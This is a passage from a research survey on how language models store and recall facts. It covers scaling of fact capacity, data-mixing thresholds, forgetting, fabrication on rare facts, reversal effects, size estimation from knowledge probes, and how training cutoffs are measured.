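Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models on real facts, such as founding dates and registered capital, from a table of 10 million companies. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity grew in proportion to model size for both the company facts and facts from Wikidata, a public database. From this trend, they estimated that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters, not counting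 its token table, and 100 passes through the data to memorize all 15 billion facts in Wikidata.

That is about 67 parameters per fact, far more than the biography results suggest. If an average Wikidata fact took as many bits as a birthday (8.5), all the facts together would take about 128 billion bits. A model storing one bit per parameter, the rate after 100 exposures, would then need about 128 billion parameters. Many Wikidata values are longer than a birthday, which may explain part of the difference. Basareh and colleagues also object that the study tuned its settings only partially, and that its results kept improving up to about 1,000 passes. The estimate extrapolates a line from models with at most half a billion parameters, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

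Allen-Zhu and Li are much more optimistic about a smaller body of knowledge. They believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words, contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters. This is a guess about how much knowledge a word of prose contains, and their experiments did not test it.

Real facts also overlap in ways that random ones do not, but Lu and colleagues found that this often doesn't save space. Learning to name a company's legal representative did not make it easier for a model to learn to name the company from the representative. The model seemed to store the two directions as separate facts. It also seemed to store the difference between two companies' longitudes separately from the longitudes themselves. Only closely matched attributes, such as a company's type and its type code, were easier to learn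 together.

Basareh and colleagues, by contrast, found that sets of facts fit into smaller networks than random ones when they contained symmetric relations (if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling) or two-step relations such as grandmother. This advantage disappeared when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, so the way Lu and colleagues trained their models may explain some of the waste they saw.

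### Fourteen billion bits and a single obituary

At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters holds 14 billion bits. This is enough for about 290 million of the artificial biographies, not counting the names, or for 1.6 billion birthdays. These totals assume that each fact comes up 1,000 times in training and that the model has nothing else to learn, so they don't establish that such a model could hold every birthday on the web.

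A birthday that appears in only one obituary gets one exposure per pass, and developers usually make about one pass through most of their training text. Lu and colleagues found that their models could memorize almost nothing accurately in fewer than 35 passes. But a fact repeated on many pages can easily get 1,000 exposures in a single pass.

A model can store less useful knowledge when other text is mixed into its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with "junk", which made up seven-eighths of the training text and consisted of biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people. Most of these people appeared once or not at all, so the model learned practically nothing about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Even with 300 exposures, it stored only a third as much as it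 had from 100 exposures without the junk. Junk that repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people did not reduce the amount of useful knowledge stored.

Labelling the useful text partly restored the model's capacity. The researchers put a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" in front of each Wikipedia paragraph. This reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. The model learned to favor labelled text during training, without any instruction about what the label meant.

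Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained a model with 410 million parameters on a mixture of ordinary web pages and 1.28 million artificial biographies, and found an abrupt threshold. When biographies made up 30% of the text or less, the model recalled almost none of their facts. At 40%, it recalled 80% of them. With the mixture fixed, there was also a threshold in model size. Small models recalled almost nothing, and accuracy jumped above 60% once the model passed a certain size.

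More training did not get a model past the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters was trained on each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times, in a mixture that was 20% biographies, and its accuracy stayed near zero. If these biographies hold about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's, the whole set comes to less than 20 million bits, which is well within the model's capacity of 140 million bits at two bits per parameter. So even 1,000 exposures are not enough if the model's capacity is better used for other text.

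Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. Training reduces the average loss over the whole mixture, so the model should use each bit of capacity where it reduces that loss most. Suppose the best possible loss on web text for a model of capacity *M* is *C* + *A*/*M*^α. As the model grows, one more bit spent on web text reduces this loss by less and less. Storing facts becomes worthwhile when

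*rp*/(1 − *r*) > *A*α/*M*^(α+1)

where *r* is the share of biographies in the mixture and *p* is the frequency of each fact within that share. If all facts are equally common, they cross this line together, which explains the sudden jump. The frequency that a fact needs falls in proportion to 1/*M*^(α+1).

The researchers tested this with 10,000 biographies that appeared at different frequencies. They predicted an exponent of 1.283 from the loss on web text and measured 1.152, which means a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Real text contains facts of many kinds and frequencies, so the total a model knows should rise more smoothly than in these experiments, even if each fact has its own threshold.

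### How facts enter a model and leave it again

The knapsack argument covers only fully trained models. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked a model with 44 million parameters as it trained on artificial biographies. The model first learned how common each answer was overall, such as how often each city appeared as a birthplace. Its accuracy on individual people then stayed near zero for a long time before the model began to learn who was born where. Doubling the number of people made this plateau almost twice as long.

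During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns it needed to connect a name with an attribute. These patterns control which earlier words the network draws on. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied what happens to a new fact in a model that is already past this stage. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They continued pretraining on the usual text and inserted invented passages, for example about "the fortieth government of Mars". Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either verbatim or paraphrased.

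Each exposure made the true continuation more probable, but the gain faded as the model trained on other text. It faded quickly at first and then more slowly, with each tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last exposure removing about the same share of the gain. Exact repetition produced larger gains than paraphrases, but they faded faster, and the two were about equal 2,000 steps into the experiment. The larger model gained more from each exposure. A model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on 170 billion.

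Chang and colleagues conclude that, to learn a fact, a model must see it again before losing what it gained from the previous exposure. If the interval between exposures is too long, the gains never add up, however long training lasts. They estimated the longest interval that still allows learning by extending lines fitted to the measured forgetting, and did not observe facts being lost completely. Reducing the number of text sequences per training step from 2,048 to 128 made the estimated interval dozens of times shorter.

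This could also explain why Gu and colleagues' model learned nothing from 3,000 exposures. Longer training repeated the biographies more often but no closer together. The result fits both limited capacity and forgetting between repetitions, and both may well play a part. The knapsack argument has the advantage of predicting how the threshold changes with model size.

Learning new facts can also make a model forget old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training on a new group of people, the model lost much of its knowledge of the original group within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new one. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. Lu and colleagues also found that facts learned later overwrite earlier ones. Rare facts are most at risk because they seldom reappear in training.

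### Fabrication arrives with knowledge

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on people who were not in its training text. During the plateau, it predicted the same spread of answers for these unseen people as for everyone else, which is the best prediction without information about the individual. As soon as it began to learn about individuals, it also began to predict particular wrong answers for unseen people with too much confidence. It was less confident about them than about people in the training text, but the difference was clear only across a whole group, so it may not be enough to tell whether a single answer is invented.

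This is worse behavior than Kalai and Vempala's theorem requires, since a calibrated model would have low confidence in each date, which would reveal that it was guessing. The training text also contained no examples of abstention, because every person in it had a complete biography. The experiment shows how a model becomes overconfident about people absent from its training text, but it cannot show whether the model would have learned to abstain if it had been trained on such examples.

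Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the other quantity in the theorem, the share of singletons. They started with very simple models that predict each item in a film record (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year) from the item before it. Such a model can easily produce a false record by joining the beginning of one true record to the end of another that shares a director. As the share of singletons in the training records rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to 50%. The theorem allows the share of false output to be lower than the singleton rate when a model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration rose with the singleton rate.

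The researchers then fine-tuned four older transformers on 10,000 artificial biographies. Again, the models made fewer false statements when the data had fewer singletons. The models had already been pretrained on other text, so the result is only indirect evidence about how singletons affect pretraining.

### Choosing text so that more facts stay

If a model learns a fact only when it appears often enough in training, a developer can help the model by giving it fewer facts. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 1.28 million biographies and the model with 410 million parameters. With all the biographies in the training mixture, the model recalled almost nothing. When they kept a random 56% of the biographies and left the biographies' share of the text unchanged, each remaining person came up more often, and the model correctly answered about 40% of the questions about the full set. When they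 kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero. The drawback of this method is that the model does not learn about the people who were left out.

Shorter wording makes each fact appear more often in training without removing anyone from the data. The researchers condensed real Wikipedia biographies into short entries giving a name, a birth date and an occupation, and added these to the original text. When the entries amounted to 10% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, it learned 20 times as many. Neither adding short entries nor removing people noticeably harmed the models' general abilities.

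The order of the training text also affects how much a model learns. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model first on text about a small group of people, then on text about everyone. Starting with the small group shortened the plateau, and by the end the model had learned more than one that had seen everyone equally often from the start. Showing some people more often throughout training also shortened the plateau, but the model learned about the less common people more slowly.

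Miao and Kearns tried repeating a small part of the data. In T5-small, a Google model, showing 5% of the biographies ten times each near the end of fine-tuning cut false statements by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, repetition helped only at the beginning of fine-tuning, when it cut false statements by 8% to 10%, and it made them more common at the end. Miao and Kearns argue that their results challenge the common practice of removing duplicates from training text. Chang and colleagues' finding that models forget facts faster after exact repetition than after paraphrase supports the practice.

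The two studies measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Miao and Kearns counted false statements in text that the models wrote freely. Repetition makes a model more likely to write about the people it has learned most about, so it invents less often. When the researchers asked T5-small for particular facts instead, its accuracy was about the same after the repetition as before. A user who asks for a particular person's birthday has already chosen the subject, and repeating other people's biographies does not teach the model a date it hasn't learned.

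## How recall in existing models depends on how often a fact was written down

Most developers don't publish their training text, so researchers can rarely count how often a fact appeared in it. They use a substitute, such as the number of documents that mention a person, and check whether it correlates with correct answers. According to *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), two papers from late 2022 began this line of work. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy correlated strongly with the number of training documents containing the entity in question. Alex Mallen and colleagues found that models answer reliably from their parameters only when the entity is popular.

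### Ten references on each of 24 topics

Invented references are useful for studying the effect of frequency because a program can check them against public indexes. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models, some of them variants of the same model, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from broad ones, such as "education", to narrow ones, such as "school dropout prevention in rural areas". As a rough measure of how often each topic had been written about, the researchers counted the works on it in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications. OpenAlex had 5.9 million works on education and 32 on rural dropout prevention.

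The researchers requested 9,120 references and got 8,913. An automated service called SourceVerify looked for each one in OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and the registries of DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications). It compared the reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the record it found. Each field that matched raised the reference's score, and each field that contradicted the record lowered it. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

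One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four checked its accuracy. In a sample of 288 references, its ratings matched those of human reviewers 94.4% of the time. Its only mistakes were failures to confirm real papers whose references contained at least one error, and it never rated an invented reference as real.

For 16 models of known size, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

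quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With 70 billion parameters and 10,000 works, *z* is −0.62 and the expected quality is 0.35. With a million works, it is 0.57. To get the same improvement on the smaller topic, the model would have to be about four times larger. In general, ten times as many works on a topic are worth about as much as a model twice the size.

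Model size alone explains 42% of the variance in quality, and size and the number of works together explain 60%. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had an average quality of 0.32, while the Qwen3 model of the same size, without reasoning, averaged only 0.05.

Small models often filled in a template instead of recalling anything. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. The small Qwen3 used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Models of intermediate size often named a real paper but got the year, the venue or a co-author wrong.

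Larger models could recall papers that were more obscure. Among the references SourceVerify confirmed, the median paper had 2,419 citations when the model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and 806 when it was the version with 405 billion. This is better evidence about frequency than the comparison of topics, because each citation is a place where somebody wrote down that paper's details.

The number of works on a topic affects how often a model has seen each one, and it also determines how many right answers there are. A model asked about education can list the ten best-known works out of millions, but only 32 works in the index match the phrase about rural dropouts. A model that knew half of the works on each topic would do much better on the first request. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their count mixes the number of facts in a topic with how often each fact appears.

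The prompt also required a list with no commentary, which gave models little opportunity to abstain. Models refused only one of the 912 requests. The experiment therefore shows when models lack references, but it probably overstates how often they would invent them for a user who allowed "I don't know" as an answer.

### Signal, noise and untested assumptions

Smith and colleagues explain their curve by interference between stored facts. A network has far fewer internal dimensions than facts to store, so it has to represent facts as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. When the model looks up one fact, the others contribute some noise. Two random directions in a space of *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, so four times as many dimensions would halve the noise. If a fact with frequency *f* leaves a signal of strength *f*^*b*, the model recalls it when

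*f*^*b* > 1/√*N*

A larger model has less noise, and a more frequent fact has a stronger signal. Either can bring a fact above the threshold.

To get from this threshold to a formula for quality, the researchers assume that the frequencies of facts follow Zipf's law. The *k*-th most common fact in a topic then has a frequency proportional to *k*^−*a*, and they estimate *a* at about 1.23 from the concepts in OpenAlex. The model recalls all facts down to a certain rank, and the share it recalls is proportional to a power of *P* times a power of *S*. The logarithm of that share is therefore a sum of two logarithms, as in the fitted formula. The S-shaped function does not follow from the theory; the researchers chose it to keep quality between 0 and 1.

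The derivation needs the signal to grow as a power of frequency, the usable dimensions as a power of model size, and the frequency of each fact as a power of the number of works. The experiment can measure only the combined effect of these three power laws. The threshold also uses the overlap between two facts, although in a real model many facts would interfere at once.

Other theories, such as Gu and colleagues' knapsack argument, also predict that larger models recall rarer facts. In their experiment, a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer, while in Smith and colleagues' formula, the same increase in size makes up for a topic having about 1,600 times fewer works. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because most new papers on a topic add new facts instead of repeating old ones. But the large difference shows that the number of works on a topic only loosely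 tracks how often a single fact appears.

### Estimating a model's size from the rare facts it recalls

If larger models recall rarer facts, we should be able to estimate a model's size from the facts it recalls, even when companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how many parameters their models have. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* attempts this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some ask when a museum or bridge opened, and others ask for a computer scientist's field and one of that person's papers or systems. Bojie Li, the paper's author, first tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A model's average score over the tiers rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variance.

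This line can also be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score. When Li left each open model out in turn and predicted its size from the rest, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. The interval is wide because a difference of only five points in the score doubles the estimated size.

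An earlier version had estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two problems. The code subtracted points for wrong answers but raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it did not. Raising these scores helped small models most, because they guess more often. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers, for instance because several researchers shared a name. After correcting both problems, Sturb and LawrenceC got about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, which they offered as a sign that the method is unreliable rather than as a better estimate.

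Li replied with estimates from a dozen combinations of scoring rules and reference models. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The current version leaves out 89 flawed questions and no longer subtracts points for wrong answers.

The correlation between model size and score has held up better than the estimates, but the choice of questions may exaggerate it. Li assigned questions to tiers by giving them to six models of increasing size, and dropped about 15% of them because a smaller model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. Such questions often have ambiguous answers, but dropping them also removes some real exceptions to the rule that larger models know more.

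Abstention causes another error, because the score counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer and so underestimates the size of a cautious model. The estimate is 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model.

Among open models of equal size, newer ones recalled no more rare facts than older ones, even though they were much better at reasoning. This result held in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made. It fits the training experiments, in which a model's capacity for facts was roughly a fixed number of bits per parameter.

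### Which mentions help a model learn a fact

A model can fail to learn a particular fact even about something famous. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares recall of names and founding years for places and institutions covered in different numbers of Wikipedia language editions. For those covered in at most five editions, the models got 30% of names and 26% of years right, on average. For those covered in 16 or more, they got 73% of names but only 47% of years. This is probably because nearly every text about a famous bridge contains its name, while few contain the year it opened.

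Recall also depends on the type of entity. Recall of journals' founding years was about 20 points better than the number of language editions would predict, while for towns and other places it was 31 points worse. A town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page, and not in texts about its weather, sports clubs or trains.

Citation counts were a similarly limited predictor of recall for the 345 computer scientists in the test. Researchers with few citations were nearly always recalled poorly, and no one with fewer than 50 was recognized by more than 15% of the models. But many researchers with over 10,000 citations were recognized by fewer than a quarter. Together, citations and the h-index, another measure of a researcher's influence, explained only about 35% of the variance in recall. Tri Dao, who developed the widely used program FlashAttention, had only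 about 3,000 citations in the index, but every model recognized the name. Researchers with common names were recognized less often, perhaps because text about one person is hard to separate from text about others with the same name.

Li concludes that recall depends on how many documents state the specific fact and connect it to the right name. Nobody measured this number directly, so this is an interpretation of the pattern. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted more directly in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, using facts on which web pages disagree. For example, some pages give Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August 1910, and others give 27 August. They collected 1,094 questions about such facts from web text that a standard quality filter would discard, keeping a question only if independent sources supported both answers. They then tested 32 models on these questions.

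The strongest model, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52% of the questions and one answer to 45%. It failed on 2%, while Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters failed on 81%. The researchers counted the documents in their collection that supported each answer. Models were less likely to fail when more documents supported the more common answer, but they usually gave only that answer. They were more likely to give both when the rarer answer had more support. An increase of one standard deviation in that support was associated with a rise of 15 percentage points in the share of responses that gave both answers.

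These documents were not the models' training text, and Pan and colleagues describe their results only as associations. The facts were also less obscure than their origin suggests, because the researchers required authoritative sources such as Wikipedia to confirm them. Still, the result tests the effect of frequency more directly than a comparison of famous and obscure people would, because both answers concern the same person and the same attribute.

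A model that leaves out the rarer date may still have stored it. When the researchers turned on reasoning in GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of questions for which it gave both answers rose by 14 percentage points. Reasoning doesn't change a model's parameters, so the model must have already stored information it wasn't using.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

Most studies of frequency count correct answers, which doesn't distinguish facts a model failed to store from facts it stored but failed to recall. To separate the two, Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from the opening summaries of Wikipedia pages and applied the tests described earlier, one with the original passage and one with ordinary questions. They asked 13 models ten questions about each fact, with eight attempts per question. They ran all but the encoding test both with and without thinking, in which the model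 writes intermediate text before it answers.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 57% | 18% | 18% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76% | 36% | 9% | 32% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 43% | 10% | 4% | 29% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14% | 1% | 1% | 13% |

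The last three columns count only encoded facts and add up to the first, apart from rounding. When answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34% in the same way. In the Gemma family, larger models encoded far more facts, but the share of facts they encoded and could not recall also rose before levelling off.

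Popularity affected recall more than storage in the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it recalled 85% of the popular ones without thinking and 63% of the unpopular ones. A small model such as Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters had a much larger gap in storage between popular and unpopular facts. Calderon and colleagues conclude that, for the best models, the difficulty with rare facts has moved from storing them to recalling them.

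This conclusion applies to a favorable set of facts, because developers often include Wikipedia several times in their training text and other websites copy its opening summaries. The researchers warn that the result may not extend to other material. Aijaz and colleagues, who tested smaller models on mostly obscure facts, found little sign that the models had stored most of the answers. A birthday that appears in a single obituary is much more like those obscure facts than like the opening of a popular English Wikipedia article.

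Despite the researchers' precautions, the encoding test may count some good guesses as stored facts. Suppose a passage describes a Scottish band formed in Glasgow in 1985 and names three of its members. The bassist's name would still be hard to guess, but a city or a record label might not be. The smallest Gemma model passed the test on only 14% of the facts, so the passages did not simply give the answers away. But a larger model may be better at both guessing and remembering. Passages about events after a model's training cutoff would be a useful comparison, because any correct completion would have to be a guess.

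The definition of a known fact also makes the gap look larger than it would to most users, because a model must pass all four questions about the fact, two in each direction. GPT-5 passed the questions that followed the order of the original text for 83% of encoded facts, and the reversed questions for 74%. It passed both for about 65% and, by subtraction, failed both for only about 8%. So in most cases where GPT-5 failed to recall a fact, it could still pass the questions in one direction.

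### Questions that run backwards

The difference between the two directions is an example of the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot give A when asked about B, as in the earlier example of Oasis and the Boardwalk club. The usual explanation is that models are trained to predict the next word, so they mostly practice a fact in the order people write it.

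Calderon and colleagues argue that the models contain the reversed fact but have difficulty recalling it. When the same questions came with four possible answers, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models, and there was little difference for the other four. The researchers reason that if the models had no link from the club to the band, they should have done poorly on the multiple-choice version too.

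A model can also get the multiple-choice question right without a link from the club back to the band. With "Oasis" among the options, it can start from each band and check where that band first played, which is the direction it learned. The result therefore shows that models can use a fact to answer a reversed question, but not that they store the fact in both directions. In Lu and colleagues' training experiments, learning one direction hardly helped a model to learn the other, which suggests that models often don't store facts in both directions.

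The same point may explain why thinking helps most with reversed questions. Thinking raised GPT-5's recall of encoded facts by 19 points for reversed questions and 12 points for direct ones, reducing the gap from nine points to two. A model that can write before answering may list some Manchester bands and check each one, much as it could check the multiple-choice options. Calderon and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

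### How thinking recovers some facts

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not recalled directly. It recovered fewer than 20% of the facts that the model had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **More varied answers.** Thinking might make a model's answers vary more, so that one of eight attempts is more likely to be right by luck. But these models became more consistent with thinking, and gave the right answer in a larger share of the eight attempts.
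- **Working the answer out.** The model might infer the fact from other facts it has stored. The researchers consider this less likely, because each question asks for a single fact and does not need a chain of reasoning.
- **Help with recall.** The text that the model writes might bring it closer to the context in which it learned the fact, much as the original Wikipedia passage does.

The evidence favors the third explanation but doesn't rule out the second. Facts that pass the encoding test tend to be easier in general, and a model usually knows more about the surrounding subject, which would also make inference easier. The result was different for the Gemma models, which had no special training in thinking and only followed an instruction to reason step by step. They were more likely to get at least one attempt right but less likely to get most attempts right, as the first explanation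 would predict.

Other tests found smaller benefits. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, thinking improved the score in 18 of 30 comparisons and raised it by an average of 2.3 points across all 30, but had no effect on the most obscure tier. In Smith and colleagues' test, thinking improved the quality of references from the smallest Qwen3 model but lowered it for the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. These results are compatible if thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has stored. The hardest questions and the references included many facts the models had probably never stored, and some models also abstain more often when they think.

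Other researchers have looked for unspoken facts in the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington State but also gives a high probability to Olympia, the right answer. When they tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on questions from the public database DBpedia, the right answer was the most probable token for 17% of the questions and among the five most probable for 58%.

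This measure is too generous to show that a model has stored a fact. A token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the right answer. Even a strict match can happen by luck. If the answer is a birthday and the model's top five tokens are all months, the right month will be among them five times in twelve by chance. With the top 100 tokens, the same model's hit rate was about 90% for the best-known entities and 87% for the least known, which suggests that the measure depends little on what the model learned about each one.

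Tao and colleagues also found that models sometimes abstained on questions they could answer. When the researchers stopped the models from answering "unsure", accuracy on the best-known DBpedia entities rose from 11% to 23% for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and from 10% to 14% for the smaller one. But accuracy stayed below a quarter, so most of the forced answers must have been wrong, and many would have been fabrications.

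Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used a model's internal activity to argue that models have "hidden knowledge", facts they hold but do not express in their answers. Calderon and colleagues, who include Gekhman, suggest that some of this knowledge is not deeply hidden, because the model may produce a fact once the prompt resembles the text it learned the fact from.

### From a correlation to a cause

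Frequent facts also differ from rare ones in other ways that could help a model recall them. They appear in more varied wordings, in both directions and next to more related facts, and the training experiments show that varied wording matters by itself. Developers also repeat sources they consider reliable, so the number of copies on the web may differ from the number the model saw. The studies of existing models cannot separate these influences. The main evidence that frequency itself improves recall comes from the experiments with invented biographies, where researchers deliberately changed how often facts appeared.

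Searching the training text can at least show whether a fact was there. In the benchmark *HALoGEN*, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues (2025) sorted false statements by likely origin. In some cases, the training text contains the right fact, but the model gets it wrong. In others, the text contains the falsehood, or a statement that the model has taken out of context. The model made up the rest, which have no source in the text. A low rate of correct answers can result from any mixture of these, and each calls for a different remedy. Researchers can do such a search only if they have access to the training text or a similar collection.

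Frequency also does little to predict whether a model that lacks a fact will abstain. On the three most obscure tiers of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, when GPT-4.1 did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of abstaining 98% to 99% of the time. The small versions of GPT-5 did so only 3% to 4% of the time. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from the models and how OpenAI trained them.

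## What models say about events near and after their training cutoff

People keep writing about an event for years, first in news reports and later in Wikipedia pages, anniversary articles, books and passing references. A developer who collects training text in December 2024 gets eight years of writing about the 2016 US election, but only a few weeks about a storm in November 2024. Because a model's recall of a fact depends on how often people have written it down, the model may recall the election well and the storm hardly at all. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls facts that emerge after the cutoff the "New Tail". Facts from the last few months before the cutoff are also long-tail facts, because the training text contains little about them.

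The text then gets older while developers train and test the model. OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o 10 months after its stated cutoff, and the open model gpt-oss-120b 13 months after its cutoff. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), this gap has been shrinking but cannot reach zero.

### Old copies in new text

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data* that a model with a single stated cutoff is often more up to date on some sources than on others. They introduced the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that best matches what the model learned.

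To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on these versions, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. If a model typically gives the next token a probability of one in 20, its perplexity is 20. A version that matches the training text, including the name of the prime minister, is easier to predict than a later version with a new name. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

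For three models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, the method gave March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama's training text included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest for Wikipedia versions from mid-2019.

The researchers then searched the training text of several models for copies of these pages. In RedPajama's training text, over 80% of the copies were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use. A crawl from 2023 contains Wikipedia text from as early as 2016, partly because other websites copy Wikipedia pages. Developers try to remove duplicates, but they missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. FalconRW's developers excluded wikipedia.org entirely, but their model still matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020.

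Removing duplicates from training data can also make a model less up to date. The Pile deliberately includes its Wikipedia copy three times. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of the model Pythia trained on the Pile without these repeats and found that its effective cutoff was earlier, because old copies from the web made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts whole passages, most of which don't concern recent events. A model can predict the 2019 version of a page better than any other version and still correctly name the winner of a 2022 election. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used verb tense instead. They gave base models phrases such as "In 1960 there", varying the year, and looked for the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" became more probable than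 "was" or "were". Across 13 models, that year was an average of 0.85 years from the end of the training text, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method.

For OLMo2-7B, whose training text ends in December 2023, the tense method gives 2024 and the perplexity method gives September 2018. Van Adrichem and colleagues count the difference as an error in the perplexity method, which is older. But that method was designed to find which version of Wikipedia a model matches best, not when data collection stopped, so both dates may be right.

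### Stated and measured cutoffs in newer models

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used ordinary questions instead. They collected 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week, and checked by hand that nobody could have reliably answered them before the event. A typical question asks who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. The prompt told models to write "I don't know" if they did not know. DeepSeek-V3 graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates when the average score changed abruptly.

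| Model | Released | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff given by the model | Measured drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Aug 2024 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Dec 2024 | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sept 2023 |
| Grok-3 | Feb 2025 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Dec 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
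| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | July 2024 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 |

For most of these models, the last drop in score comes within about three months of the stated cutoff. The exception is gpt-oss-120b, whose score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past the stated date, because developers publish cutoffs to warn users about unreliable answers, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later.

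Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such early drops may reflect separate phases of training. However, 11 of their 35 models, made by nine companies, show a drop in the second half of February 2023, which suggests a shared cause. The questions may be harder from that point on, or the web text that all these companies use may have changed.

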